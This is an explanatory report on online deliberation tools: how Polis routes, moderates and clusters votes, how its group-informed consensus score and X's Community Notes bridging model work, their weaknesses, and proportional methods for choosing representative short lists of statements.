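Polis takes independent statements of up to 140 characters. Anyone can vote on one without having read the others, so the software can send it to any participant. Small and colleagues left out reply threads to make it harder for individuals to take a conversation off topic. Without replies, nobody can attach a condition to someone else's idea. A resident who wants late buses only if a charge on drivers funds them has to write a new statement, and anyone who disagrees with it could be objecting to the buses or to the charge. Duplicates also build up as a conversation grows, since few people will check several hundred statements before adding their own.

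Some platforms let contributions refer to each other. In LiquidFeedback, Grossi's example, a participant can propose an improvement to an existing idea. This suits drafting, but a vote on the improvement means little if the voter hasn't read the original, so each layer of replies adds reading and leaves fewer informed voters. A platform can also require a structure, such as a premise and a conclusion. For example, a participant might write that night-shift nurses can't get home, so the buses should run until midnight. Software can then separate people who doubt the premise from people who accept it but still oppose the later buses. Grossi cautions that a fixed format constrains what people can say, and it will probably put off those who don't usually write arguments.

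The choice of vote format involves a similar trade between effort and detail.

| Format | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Agree, disagree or pass | Quick to answer, and shows opposition as well as support | People can agree with everything; a pass may mean "unclear", "no opinion" or "too technical" |
| Choice between two statements | Makes people set priorities | Doesn't show whether they like either one |
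| Ranking of several statements | Ranking five gives ten comparisons at once | People must read all five first, and later statements are missing |
| Score | Records strength of feeling | One person's 7 may be another's 9 |

In *Wiki surveys*, Salganik and Levy (2012) call All Our Ideas greedy because it lets people judge as many pairs as they like. They also want wiki surveys to be adaptive, so that earlier answers determine what comes next. In October 2010, the New York City Mayor's Office started a wiki survey with 25 seed ideas for a "greener, greater" city. Over about four months, 1,436 people gave 31,893 responses and submitted 464 ideas, of which the office accepted 244. Respondents had written eight of the ten highest-scoring ideas. One of these, which spanned the separate policy areas of energy and freight, was to plug ships into the electricity grid so that they wouldn't idle in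 port.

If the survey had kept exactly ten responses per person and dropped anyone who gave fewer, as a normal questionnaire might, it would have lost about three-quarters of the data. The drawback of letting people answer as many times as they like is that a few enthusiasts supply much of the total. In the simple live score on the website, someone who answers 100 times has 100 times the influence of someone who answers once. The fuller statistical model reduces this problem.

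By the end, the New York survey had 269 ideas, which make 36,046 possible pairs, so many that the average pair got less than one answer. But the average idea came up in more than 200 comparisons, and the model uses those to estimate the rest. To keep the seed ideas from getting a disproportionate share of the answers, a "catch-up" rule makes a pair with no votes four times as likely to appear as a pair with three. Choosing pairs at random also slows down anyone trying to cheat, because with 269 ideas and a uniform draw, any one idea comes up about once in every 135 pairs.

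### How Polis picks the next statement

Polis shows one statement at a time and draws it at random with unequal weights. *It Takes Three to Converse* gives the formula as it stands in the source code. For a statement with *A* agrees, *P* passes and *S* votes in all, the software estimates an agree rate *a* = (*A* + 1)/(*S* + 2) and a pass rate *p* = (*P* + 1)/(*S* + 2). The weight is then

priority = [(1 − *p*) × (*E* + 1) × *a* × (1 + 8 × 2^(−*S*/5))]²

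*E*, the extremity, is large for statements that separate people on the opinion map. According to Small and colleagues, the first term lowers the priority of statements that people often pass on, which may be unclear or irrelevant. The second favours statements that help place a participant on the map, and the third favours likely consensus. The last term is a bonus for new statements, which starts at 9 and falls towards 1 as votes come in. Squaring exaggerates the differences. A participant's chance of seeing a statement next is its priority divided by the total priority of all the statements they could still see.

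These are the priorities when *E* is zero:

| Votes so far | Priority |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1 |
| 3 agree | 16.1 |
| 3 disagree | 1.0 |
| 3 pass | 0.06 |
| 10 agree | 6.4 |
| 10 disagree | 0.05 |
| 10 agree and 10 disagree | 0.5 |

The first three votes on a statement strongly affect how soon other people see it. Suppose a participant has 100 statements left to see, of which 99 are evenly divided with 20 votes each and one is new. The new statement has a 9 per cent chance of coming up next, compared with 1 per cent in an equal draw. If its first three voters pass, the chance drops to about one in 800, and a fourth vote may take a long time to come. The Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing* mentions a debate over whether this hurts expert contributions, since people may pass on technical language they don't understand.

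Agreement and disagreement don't count equally either. After ten votes, a statement that everyone agreed with has 121 times the priority of one that everyone disagreed with, and after thirty votes 961 times. If most residents oppose a second car park, "Don't build a second car park" will collect far more votes than "Build a second car park", so the convener will have less data on what people reject. The Computational Democracy Project's *Semi Randomly* says that any accepted statement might appear to anyone at any time, "to ensure an even spread of votes". Any statement can appear, because no priority ever reaches exactly zero, but weights that differ by a factor of 121 don't spread votes evenly.

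Gelauff found that a software error disabled the formula from March 2025 to July 2026, so Polis drew statements with equal probability, as it had by design until January 2018. If conveners used the standard software in that period and their reports describe weighted routing, those descriptions are wrong. Their data may be easier to interpret in one respect, because early voters didn't influence which statements later voters saw. But statements submitted late weren't shown more often to make up for the votes they had missed.

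### The convener's hand

Conveners influence the results before anyone votes by writing seed statements. In the 119 conversations, they wrote a median of 23 seeds per conversation, and one convener wrote 142. Seeds made up a median of 17.6 per cent of the final list of statements. The first participants also have little else to vote on.

Participants like opening seeds less than each other's statements. Among statements with at least seven votes from people other than the author, 70.1 per cent of opening seeds won majority agreement, compared with 84.2 per cent of participants' statements. Disagreement made up 29.4 per cent of votes on opening seeds and 17.0 per cent of votes on participants' statements.

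Conveners may be out of touch, or they may be seeding both sides of a dispute in order to map it, while participants often write things that few would oppose. The process also widens the gap. The 84.2 per cent covers only statements that moderators approved, and routing cuts off an unpopular statement from a participant after a few votes, whereas an unpopular seed statement has already collected votes from the first arrivals. Gelauff suggests comparing these results with conversations held during the routing error to see how much of the difference comes from the software, but doesn't make the comparison.

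In New York, by contrast, residents' ideas scored lower on average than the seed ideas from the Mayor's Office, although their scores varied more and they took most of the top places. Voters there chose between two ideas, which is a harder test than asking people whether they agree with one, and the city had already developed its seed ideas as policies through earlier outreach.

The convener then moderates the statements. Under strict moderation, nobody else sees a new statement until the convener approves it. Otherwise it appears at once and the convener can remove it later. Of the 115 conversations with a known policy, 59 used strict moderation. Polis doesn't notify authors of the convener's decision.

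Participants in 112 of the conversations submitted 37,366 statements. Conveners rejected 45 per cent of them, approved 38 per cent and left the rest undecided. Fewer than half of all submitted statements got a vote from another participant. A few huge conversations dominate these totals, but in the median conversation nearly nine in ten statements got such a vote. Rejecting many statements can be reasonable. In Taiwan's 2015 consultation on Uber, moderators cut nearly 200 statements to 98 by removing unclear, irrelevant and repeated ones. Polis had no weighted routing at the time, so every remaining duplicate would have used up votes.

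When a convener rejects a statement that people have already voted on, Polis ignores those votes in its analysis. Gelauff counted 180,944 such votes. People cast 89 per cent of them, and the rest were recorded automatically for whoever wrote the statement. At 32.5 votes per person, about 5,000 people would have cast that 89 per cent. Some votes are lost because Polis doesn't allow edits, so a convener who spots a typo has to reject the statement and post a new one with no votes.

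Moderators could use their role to remove views they dislike. Gelauff compared 1,212 rejected statements that had at least ten votes from other people with surviving statements from the same conversations. The rejected statements drew 9.3 points less agreement, mostly because more people passed on them, not because more people disagreed. This is consistent with moderators mainly removing confusing or irrelevant text. However, the 1,212 are only a small fraction of all rejected statements, and most of the others had too few votes to judge. An average could also hide individual cases of bias, such as a convener who deleted every criticism of the mayor.

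Polis also records every author as agreeing with their own statement, without asking them. Gelauff tested this assumption by using authors' earlier votes to predict their views of their own statements. Of the 6,980 statements with enough data, the method predicted that the author would disagree with 18.5 per cent. Some people do submit a claim to see how others react, but many of these predictions are probably wrong, because the method predicted only slightly more support for authors' own statements than for the next statement they voted on. The automatic vote hardly affects the result for a statement with 80 votes, but if only four other people have voted and they are evenly split, it raises agreement from 50 to 60 per cent.

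Moderation also affects whether participants can vote on every statement. In 48 of the conversations, people tended to run out of statements, and the median participant voted on 93 per cent of those available. In another 64, which kept adding statements, the median participant voted on 15 per cent. Participants in both groups spent 226 seconds on their first session, but those with shorter lists cast 33 votes and the others 27. Perhaps people speed up when they can see the end of the list, but the conversations differed in many other ways, and nobody assigned list lengths at random. A short list gives denser data, but newcomers' ideas may never reach another voter.

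### What incomplete votes can show

A convener can estimate support for a single statement without having every participant vote on it. If the people who see the statement are chosen at random, 80 votes give about the same precision whether the conversation has 300 participants or 30,000. It is much harder to learn which statements the same people support, which the convener needs to know to find opinion groups or choose a list of statements that represents everyone.

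*Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difficulty with an example that also works for the town centre. Half the residents approve only of closing Market Street, and the other half approve of both cheaper parking and a second car park. All three statements therefore have 50 per cent support. A convener who can report two of them should include the closure, because otherwise half the residents would have no statement they approve of. But if nobody has voted on more than one statement, the data can't distinguish the closure from the other two, and a random choice of two will leave it out one time in three. More votes on single statements wouldn't help, so the convener needs people who have voted on two of them.

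With hundreds of statements, most combinations are never shown to enough participants. The Uber consultation had 197 statements, and each participant voted on about 10.6, or 5 per cent. Halpern and colleagues prove that if a platform decides in advance who will see which statements, the number of voters it needs to guarantee fair representation can, in the worst case, grow at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of statements. At that rate, doubling the number of statements would multiply the number of voters needed by 2,048. If the platform instead uses earlier votes to choose what to show next, the number of voters needed for a list of fixed length grows only slightly faster than the number of statements.

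Lindeboom and colleagues find a smaller gap between fixed and adaptive plans for an easier goal, which is to choose a list that gives as many people as possible at least one statement they approve of. The number of votes needed grows at least with the square of the number of statements for fixed plans, and roughly in proportion to the number of statements for adaptive ones. The researchers warn that some of their methods would still need a great many votes at practical sizes, though the methods did better in tests than the worst case.

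Halpern and colleagues tested their approach on 13 Polis datasets, giving each simulated participant 20 votes. The best adaptive method met their standard of representation in 83 per cent of cases. Picking the most approved statements met it in 62 per cent, even with access to every vote. The test conditions favoured the adaptive method in two ways. The real data had too many blanks, so the researchers filled them with software predictions, which make people look more consistent than they are. Every simulated participant also cast 20 votes, whereas a quarter of the people in Gelauff's data cast six or fewer in their first session.

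Adaptive routing also has a political drawback. The first people to vote help decide which statements are shown enough to be judged fairly, so an organised group has a reason to vote early. A fixed plan avoids this because no voter can influence what others see.

### Checks a convener can run

The first of these checks belongs before the launch, and several of the others also need planning in advance.

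1. Multiply the expected number of participants by 30 votes and divide by the expected number of statements. If the answer is below 100, recruit more people or accept fewer statements. Planning on 30 votes is optimistic for an audience with little interest in the subject.

2. Reserve some of each person's votes for statements drawn with equal probability, perhaps ten out of thirty, and use only those to report levels of support. The weighted draw can supply the rest. This needs access to the platform's routing, and it slows down the mapping of opinion.

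3. Seed a few proposals in both a positive and a negative wording, and show the two versions to different people. Agreement with one should roughly match disagreement with the other. A large gap means that the wording, or a habit of agreeing, is affecting the result.

4. Stop accepting new statements several days before voting closes. Halpern and colleagues recommend a deadline because statements that arrive too late for enough votes lose any guarantee of fair treatment. Few early participants come back, so a late statement mostly records the views of late arrivals. Comparing how early and late arrivals voted on the same seeds will show whether that matters.

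5. Write the moderation rules before the first submission arrives. Afterwards, publish the rejected statements with reasons, leaving out abuse and personal details. A second person can judge a sample of them without knowing the first decision.

6. Recount the results without the authors' automatic votes, and mark any statement whose majority disappears. Check the coding too. Polis's database stores an agree as −1, while the exported file reverses the sign, so someone who mixes the two sources can turn the town's favourite idea into its least popular.

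7. If the software estimates missing votes, hide a tenth of the real ones and see how well it predicts them. The benchmark is a guess that gives everyone the majority view on each statement. Run the test separately for people who cast fewer than ten votes. If the software can't beat the benchmark for them, its estimates say nothing about what those people think as individuals.

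## Mapping opinion groups and finding statements they all accept

Before sorting participants into opinion groups, Polis fills in each missing vote with the average of the votes cast on that statement, rather than predicting how that participant would vote. Its measure of common ground depends on the groups, so errors in the filled-in votes or the grouping carry through to the list of statements the convener receives.

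### From votes to a map

Small and colleagues describe the analysis in four steps, the first of which fills in missing votes. Polis counts an agree as 1, a disagree as −1 and a pass as 0, then fills each empty cell with the average vote on that statement. In the town-centre matrix, Chloe never voted on late buses. Of the four people who did, three agreed and one disagreed, so she gets the average of 0.5. Polis then subtracts each statement's average from every entry in its column, which turns Chloe's entry into zero, so her missing vote doesn't move her towards either side.

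People with few votes end up near the middle of the map, where they look like moderates. Polis therefore sets the seven-vote minimum and moves the remaining participants outwards. It multiplies each person's distance from the centre by √(*C*/*V*), where *C* is the number of statements and *V* is the number that the person voted on. With 128 statements, someone who cast 32 votes moves twice as far out, and someone who cast seven moves 4.3 times as far. The correction assumes that people's missing votes would follow the pattern of the votes they cast. Weighted routing undermines this assumption by favouring statements that separate people. Small and colleagues concede that their approach is "somewhat ad hoc".

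The second step turns the matrix into a two-dimensional map. With 128 statements, each participant is a point in a space of 128 dimensions, too many to draw. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which participants differ most, then, among the directions at right angles to it, the one along which they differ most. Polis uses these two directions as the axes of its map. Together they define the plane closest to all the points, measured by the total squared distance from the points to the plane.

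Each axis is a set of weights, one per statement. To place a participant, the software multiplies each of their centred votes by its weight and adds up the results. For the five people in the town-centre example, the first axis has these weights:

| Statement | Weight on the first axis |
|---|---|
| Run the buses until midnight | −0.42 |
| Close Market Street to cars | −0.38 |
| Cut parking charges | +0.66 |
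| Build a second car park | +0.49 |

The software places Chloe at −1.2, Ben at −1.1, Ana at −0.7, Dev at +1.0 and Elif at +1.9. This separates the two sides of the argument about cars without using the text of the statements. Ana looks more moderate than Ben mainly because she never voted on parking charges.

This one axis captures 62 per cent of the variation among the five. Axes capture less in real conversations. In Taiwan's consultation on Uber, the first axis captured 22 per cent of the variation and the second 6.2 per cent, so the map left out nearly three-quarters. The first axis separated Uber's supporters from its opponents, and the second seemed to follow attitudes to regulation. These labels are interpretations. The University of Melbourne's *The Polis visualisation* explains that the axes don't represent any particular comment or variable.

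The third step draws the groups with k-means, a standard clustering method. The software places a chosen number of centres on the map, assigns each participant to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats until nobody changes group. Suppose it starts on the town's first axis with one centre at Ana and another at Elif. Ben and Chloe join Ana, and Dev joins Elif. The centres move to −1.0 and +1.5, nobody switches, and the groups are final. (Polis first makes up to 100 small clusters and then groups those, which saves computing time.)

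Finally, Polis chooses the number of groups by trying two, three, four and five and comparing their silhouette scores. A participant's silhouette is their average distance to the nearest other group minus their average distance to their own group, divided by the larger of the two. A value near 1 means the person clearly belongs in their group, and a value near 0 means they are on the border between two groups. Polis uses the number of groups with the best score, but the display changes only after a new number has scored best four times in a row.

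### Group-informed consensus

With the groups in place, Polis can look for statements that all of them accept. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* defines the score. For each group, the software estimates the chance that a random member agrees, with the same formula that routing uses for all participants:

estimated agreement = (agrees + 1) / (votes + 2)

It then multiplies the groups' estimates together. The added 1 and 2 stop a single early vote from producing an estimate of 0 or 100 per cent. Passes count as votes, so a pass lowers the score as much as a disagreement does.

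Suppose 100 people form a group of 60 and a group of 40, and everyone votes on two statements.

| | Group of 60 | Group of 40 | Overall agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 54 agree (55/62 = 0.89) | 10 agree (11/42 = 0.26) | 64% | 0.23 |
| Statement Y | 36 agree (37/62 = 0.60) | 26 agree (27/42 = 0.64) | 62% | 0.38 |

X wins a simple count, but Y wins clearly on group-informed consensus because a low rate in either group lowers the product. The formula is meant to do this. The Computational Democracy Project wants to prevent a "tyranny of the majority" and says that even one small group, if united, can keep a statement from scoring well.

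That protection can let a small group outweigh a large majority. Suppose the groups have 95 and 5 members. A statement supported by 90 people in the large group and nobody in the small one scores 0.13, while one supported by 48 and 3 scores 0.29. The formula therefore ranks a proposal that 51 per cent accept above one that 90 per cent accept. That may be right if the five are the only people who live on Market Street, but not if they simply press "disagree" on everything, and the score is the same in both cases.

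The score can also make a ranked list misleading. A statement that nobody has voted on gets ½ from each group, so with two groups it scores 0.25, which ranks it above X. A convener should therefore ignore scores based on only a few votes. Scores from different conversations also aren't comparable, because 70 per cent agreement in every group gives 0.49 with two groups and 0.17 with five.

Multiplying the groups' approval rates favours equal numbers of supporters from each group rather than equal rates of support. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 60 people approve of a statement and the groups have 70 and 30 members. If 60 per cent of each group approve, the product (without the added 1 and 2) is 0.36. If 30 people from each group approve, it rises to 0.43, although fewer than half of the larger group now support the statement. Remesh,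 the commercial platform, instead uses the lowest approval rate in any group, which favours equal rates. Choosing a formula therefore settles the political question of whether 30 members of a minority should count for as much as 30 members of a majority twice its size.

### Would the same people form the same groups again?

All these scores depend on how the software groups people. Suppose it had divided the same 100 people into two halves that each mixed the two sides of their dispute, with 32 supporters of X and 31 supporters of Y in each half. X would then score 0.40 and Y 0.38, which reverses their ranking even though no votes have changed.

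The number of groups is also partly an artefact of the software. Polis can report only two to five groups, so it would split even a united town into two groups. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff reran the clustering on each conversation's final votes, using Polis's own limits on the number of groups.

| Number of groups | Reported by Polis (114 conversations) | Recomputed from the final votes (112 conversations) |
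|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85 | 70 |
| 3 | 20 | 15 |
| 4 | 6 | 15 |
| 5 | 3 | 12 |

The reported and recomputed numbers matched in 70 of the 112 conversations where Gelauff had both. The recomputed number was higher in 33 and lower in 9. Gelauff doesn't claim that the new numbers are more correct. The numbers differ because Polis updates its map continuously while people vote, and each update starts from the previous one. The reported groups therefore depend on earlier updates and may not be the ones that best fit the final votes. Random starting positions matter much less, since repeated runs gave identical results in 97.8 per cent of cases.

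Even when the number of groups matches, the same people may not be grouped together. Gelauff couldn't meaningfully recover the reported groups from the exported data, because Polis doesn't export the intermediate steps. According to the Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups*, the groups help participants understand their position relative to others, so this is a problem for Polis. Someone's placement in Group B may reflect the order in which votes arrived as well as their own opinions.

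Grossi questions the methods themselves. Filling blanks with averages is crude, even apart from the democratic objection to filling them at all. In practice this understates people's views more than it misstates them, because a filled cell becomes zero, but it can still put people in the wrong group. Grossi also notes that principal component analysis wasn't designed for binary data such as approvals and disapprovals. It treats votes as measurements on a continuous scale, with a pass exactly halfway between agreeing and disagreeing, which poorly describes someone who passed because the statement was unclear.

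Grossi objects that k-means can be unfair to individuals. It minimises the total squared distance between participants and their group's centre, which may leave some people in a group whose centre is far from their views. Grossi points to fair clustering, a family of methods designed to protect these people. One version requires that no set of participants large enough to deserve a group could break away and all be closer to a shared centre. With five groups, a set is large enough if it contains at least a fifth of the participants. A minority of 5 per cent would therefore get no guarantee, and fair clustering can't correct distortions that earlier steps introduced into the map.

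Blair and colleagues tested how missing votes affect the final ranking. They took complete approval ballots from the French presidential elections of 2002 and 2007, deleted some of the votes, and compared the new ranking of candidates with the original. The Polis ranking deteriorated noticeably once fewer than half the votes remained. When they imitated Polis's weighted routing and kept only a small share of the votes, the ranking tended to come out in the wrong order. In the Polis datasets in PrefLib, a public library of voting data, the median share of filled cells in the table of participants and statements is 15.5 per cent.

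Even with no votes missing, Polis's method for finding common ground ranked François Bayrou, a centrist approved of by 47 per cent of the 2007 voters, eleventh of twelve candidates. The researchers' proposed alternatives ranked him first. The exact figures may not carry over to a typical consultation, because these elections had 12 and 16 candidates, far fewer than the usual number of statements, and the researchers clustered voters once at the end instead of continuously.

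A convener can check for this problem after voting closes. Gelauff recommends a fresh analysis of the complete data. That analysis is worth repeating with different numbers of groups and with a random tenth of participants left out. If the same statements stay near the top, unstable groups do little harm. The report shouldn't call statements common ground if they don't stay there.

### Measuring agreement without fixed groups

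Bridging, or rewarding approval from people who usually disagree, doesn't strictly require groups. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), a study of Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, notes that a convener can also define the groups in advance. Groups such as Israelis and Palestinians then stay the same as new votes come in. But in a dispute about buses, nobody knows beforehand how opinion will divide, and a convener who groups people by age or postcode may miss the actual division.

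Blair and colleagues avoid having to decide who belongs to which camp by looking at every pair of people who approve of a statement and asking how often the two disagree about other things. A statement scores higher when it has more approving pairs and when those pairs disagree more elsewhere. In the town-centre matrix, late buses and the closure of Market Street have the same approval rate. Ana, Ben and Dev approve of the buses. Ana and Dev disagree on one of the two statements that both voted on, and Ben and Dev disagree on two of three. Ana, Ben and Chloe approve of the closure, and no two of them disagree on anything that both voted on. The closure therefore scores zero, and the late buses rank higher.

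This measure stayed much more stable when votes were missing. Its weakness is that it counts every statement equally as evidence of disagreement, so twenty near-identical complaints about parking count as twenty separate disputes. Blair and colleagues think this is mostly reasonable, since contentious issues attract more statements, but it also gives an organised group a reason to submit large numbers of statements.

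The biggest working example of bridging without fixed groups is Community Notes, on the social network X. Users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate them as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Until 28 February 2022, a note needed only a majority of raters to find it helpful. The platform then switched to a model designed to separate helpfulness from political agreement. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) compares the months before and after the switch and reports that polarization fell, though this kind of comparison can't rule out other causes.

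The model predicts each rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, as a sum of four terms:

rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

The first term, μ, is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful. The term *i*ᵤ is this rater's generosity, and *i*ₙ is the note's helpfulness. In the last term, *f*ᵤ is the rater's viewpoint and *f*ₙ is the note's slant. Their product raises the prediction when they have the same sign, meaning the rater shares the note's slant, and lowers it when their signs differ. The software finds the values of all these terms that best reproduce the ratings, without any labels for who is on the left or the right.

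Suppose μ is 0.2 and the raters have average generosity, with viewpoints of either +0.8 or −0.8. The table shows two invented notes.

| | Predicted rating from the + side | Predicted rating from the − side | Average if nine in ten raters are on the + side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note A: helpfulness 0.25, slant 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.74 |
| Note B: helpfulness 0.45, slant 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

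Note A has the higher average rating because its raters were inclined to favour it. X shows Note B, because a note needs a helpfulness score of at least 0.40 and a slant between −0.5 and 0.5, among other conditions. Laprevotte (2026) explains in *Needs More Ratings* that the fitting procedure penalises the helpfulness terms five times as heavily as the viewpoint terms, so when shared viewpoint could explain a note's support, the model attributes most of that support to viewpoint.

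X classes a note as not helpful if its score is below −0.05. According to *Auditing the Auditors* (2026), this classification can also count against the raters who called the note helpful, which gives raters a reason to guess what others will think.

The model's major advantage over Polis's groups is that outsiders can rerun it, because X publishes the code and data. When *Request a Note* (2025) did so, 99.7 per cent of its results matched the statuses on the platform. But the model measures disagreement along only one dimension. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that X limits it this way "to avoid overfitting" and expects to add dimensions as the data grow. Until then, a note that divides people along some other line can appear neutral.

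### Slow, selective and open to manipulation

X publishes only about 9 per cent of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post, according to Laprevotte. Earlier studies that Laprevotte cites found that about 80 per cent of a post's engagement had already happened by the time its note appeared. Meta, which adopted X's algorithm in January 2025, publishes 6 per cent of proposed notes. It has judged its system too slow and too vulnerable to manipulation to extend the pilot to more countries. Notes cut reshares of misleading posts by 45 to 62 per cent where they appear, but so few appear in time that their effect across the platform has been limited.

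Much of the bottleneck arises because the model treats each note as if it had already received about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. If a note's ratings average 0.5 after the model adjusts for each rater's generosity and viewpoint, it needs 36 ratings to reach the threshold of 0.40, by Laprevotte's formula. With an average of 0.6, it needs 18. Of 529,847 notes that failed only on the helpfulness score, about a third would have passed with more ratings of the same quality. Among the older notes in that third, 44 per cent got no further ratings from established raters after the first day.

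Language models have made the queue longer because X has allowed AI note writers since July 2025 and every note still needs human raters. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note as soon as its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of several notes that X has already published. The measures include support and opposition on each side of the viewpoint scale. In a replay of 857,256 notes, the rule reproduced 75 per cent of X's publications and added 35,945 more. Raters thought the additions were about as good as the notes that only X's system published. The median time saved was 0.9 hours, which is modest next to an average delay of 26 hours. A replay also can't show how people would have reacted to notes that never appeared.

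The caution is meant to guard against manipulation. Laprevotte cites simulations in which a coordinated minority of 5 to 20 per cent of raters could suppress helpful notes, and other work in which accounts faked agreement across the political divide. X has further defences, including a search for cliques of accounts that rate together and a waiting period in which provisional notes collect more ratings. *Gaming Consensus* (2026), a study of coordinated manipulation, examines only the core model without these defences, so a weakness it finds may not exist on the live platform.

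Attackers can also manipulate group-informed consensus by faking agreement. Suppose 20 fake accounts imitate the smaller group's votes until Polis places them in it, and then all agree with Statement X. Support for X in that group rises from 10 of 40 to 30 of 60, and its score rises from 0.23 to 0.44, above Statement Y's. This takes more effort than stuffing a simple count, because the attackers first have to vote convincingly on other statements. But Polis shows participants which statements distinguish each group, so an attacker can see what to imitate.

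### Bland statements and unpopular minorities

A system that rewards agreement may favour vague statements. "The town centre should be a pleasant place for everyone" would probably win more agreement than an actual plan for Market Street. In the Uber consultation, the method found both vague and specific points of agreement. Both sides accepted that the government should regulate transport fairly, which settles very little. They also accepted that UberX drivers should carry liability insurance for passengers, which a legislator can write into law.

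*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vague statements do better. It counts a statement as ambiguous if readers disagree about what it allows in many specific cases, such as whether "make the town centre greener" rules out a second car park with trees around it. Each case is scored 4*x*(1 − *x*), where *x* is the average verdict on whether the statement allows it. The score is 0 when everyone gives the same clear answer and 1 when the verdicts split evenly. A statement's ambiguity is its average score over all the cases. Language models wrote the cases and acted as the readers.

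In four Polis datasets, one from the Uber consultation and three from Austria's citizens' assembly on climate, ambiguous statements were no better at winning support from both opinion groups than clearer ones. Among statements that an AI system had drafted for small British discussion groups, the more ambiguous ones received fewer "strongly agree" responses and more "slightly agree" and neutral ones, but about as much disagreement.

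This weakens the objection but doesn't fully answer it. The simulated readers matched human judgments only moderately (a rank correlation of 0.48) in a test of 20 university speech policies, and nobody checked them against people on the Polis statements. More importantly, a statement can be clear but trivial, such as "empty the litter bins more often". Dong and colleagues measured vagueness, so a list of clear, cheap and uncontroversial requests would pass their test even if it avoided everything the town is arguing about.

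A different bridging measure may still rank platitudes highly. Blair and colleagues applied theirs to a Polis conversation about Seattle's $15 minimum wage, and the version based on pairs of approvers ranked first a statement that began "Something needs to be done to address income inequality". That statement had the highest approval of the three top choices they compared. They suggest asking moderators or a language model to rate how substantial each statement is, so that platitudes count for less as evidence of where opinion divides. This could improve the map, but it wouldn't lower a platitude's own rank unless the convener also used the rating to rank statements, and someone would then have to decide what counts as a platitude.

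Minorities with a justified complaint have more to lose. Suppose five residents use wheelchairs and want a ramp at the town hall. All five agree, and so do 38 of the other 95, while the rest pass or object to the cost. Even if the software recognises the five as a group, the ramp scores 0.34. Emptying the bins, which four of the five and 86 of the others support, scores 0.64. The product lets a small group block other people's statements but doesn't help the group's own statements score well. Polis would probably not recognise the five as a group anyway, because they may disagree about everything except the ramp.

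The problem is more serious for factual claims, since agreement doesn't make a claim true. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the programme across languages, repeats the criticism that bridging may neglect claims that are verifiable but contentious. Defenders can point to a finding, cited by Laprevotte, that medical professionals judged 98 per cent of notes about COVID-19 vaccines on X to be accurate. That is good evidence about the notes that appeared, but it doesn't show how many accurate notes X withheld because one side disliked them.

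Polis partly addresses this problem by also reporting the statements that distinguish each group. It divides the estimated agreement inside a group by the estimated agreement among everyone else, and combines this ratio with a test of statistical confidence. The ramp statement has a ratio of 2.1, so it could appear on the wheelchair users' list if Polis had identified them as a group. A convener who publishes only the consensus list leaves this information out.

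Supporters of bridging can also argue that it aims to help people live with disagreement, and that a modest shared list may be a good place to start. Researchers can measure whether it does help, though not by counting agreed statements. *Bridging Systems* suggests tracking signs of how people treat one another over time, such as how often users dehumanise each other in a week. *Computing Consensus* (2026), a critical study of Polis, argues more broadly that technologists who present AI as a way to save democracy also promote a particular idea of what democracy is. Putting cross-group agreement at the top of a report reflects one such idea, and campaigners for an unpopular right have good reason to reject it.

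The wheelchair users need a place on the list that the council reads, even if not everyone else wants a ramp. A bridging score can't reserve that place for them. Slates are designed to do so by dividing a fixed number of places among participants' views, but five people in a hundred have a strong claim to a place only if the list is long enough.

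## Choosing a short list of statements that represents everyone

Suppose 100 residents have voted on a list of proposals, and the council will read only five. Sixty residents approve of the same dozen proposals for getting cars out of the town centre. The other forty approve of the same dozen proposals for making driving easier, and neither group approves of anything on the other's list. The five proposals with the most approvals would all come from the first dozen, so the council would read nothing that the forty voted for.

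Halpern and colleagues point out that the same thing happens with a 51 to 49 split. They also tested this on votes from two Reddit forums at roughly opposite ends of American politics. When they picked the ten most approved comments, about a quarter of the 608 voters approved of at most one. A proportional rule cut that share to less than a tenth, but the share of voters who approved of seven or more also fell, from about 60 to about 40 per cent.

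Proportional approval voting gives less weight to each additional statement on a list that the same resident approves of. Each resident adds 1 point to the list's total for the first statement they approve of, ½ for the second, ⅓ for the third, and so on. The rule chooses the list with the highest total.

| Places for the 60 and the 40 | Points from the 60 | Points from the 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
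| 5 and 0 | 137 | 0 | 137 |
| 4 and 1 | 125 | 40 | 165 |
| 3 and 2 | 110 | 60 | 170 |
| 2 and 3 | 90 | 73 | 163 |

The best slate has three statements for the sixty and two for the forty, in proportion to their numbers. Lindeboom and colleagues used a looser standard, under which the best slate gives as many people as possible at least one statement they approve of. By that standard, the last three slates in the table are equally good, and so is a slate with one statement for the sixty and four for the forty. Grossi counts both standards as meanings of "representative" and adds that almost all the work on slates has been academic.

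### What a group of twenty can demand

Justified representation is a minimum standard that a convener can check for any slate. With *n* participants and *k* places, a slate fails if at least *n*/*k* people all approve of the same statement but none of them approves of anything on the slate. With 100 people and five places, *n*/*k* is 20, so if 20 people all approve of the same statement, at least one of them must approve of something on the slate. The five most approved statements fail this test because the forty drivers all approve of the same dozen statements, but of none on the slate.

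The standard is weak in two ways. If one of the twenty approves of something on the slate, the group no longer has a claim, and the other nineteen are too few to make their own. A single popular statement can also be enough to meet the standard. If all 100 residents want the council to empty the litter bins more often, a slate with that statement passes whatever the other four statements are. For this reason, Halpern and colleagues excluded from their Polis tests any comments with more than 60 per cent approval. They also used a stricter version, under which a group twice the minimum size that agrees on two statements must include someone who approves of at least two on the slate.

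*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) proposes balanced justified representation, which matches each participant to one statement on the slate and gives every statement the same number of participants, here twenty. It works with ratings as well as approvals. A slate fails if, however the convener does the matching, there are at least twenty people who all rate one other statement at or above a certain level and their own matched statements below that level.

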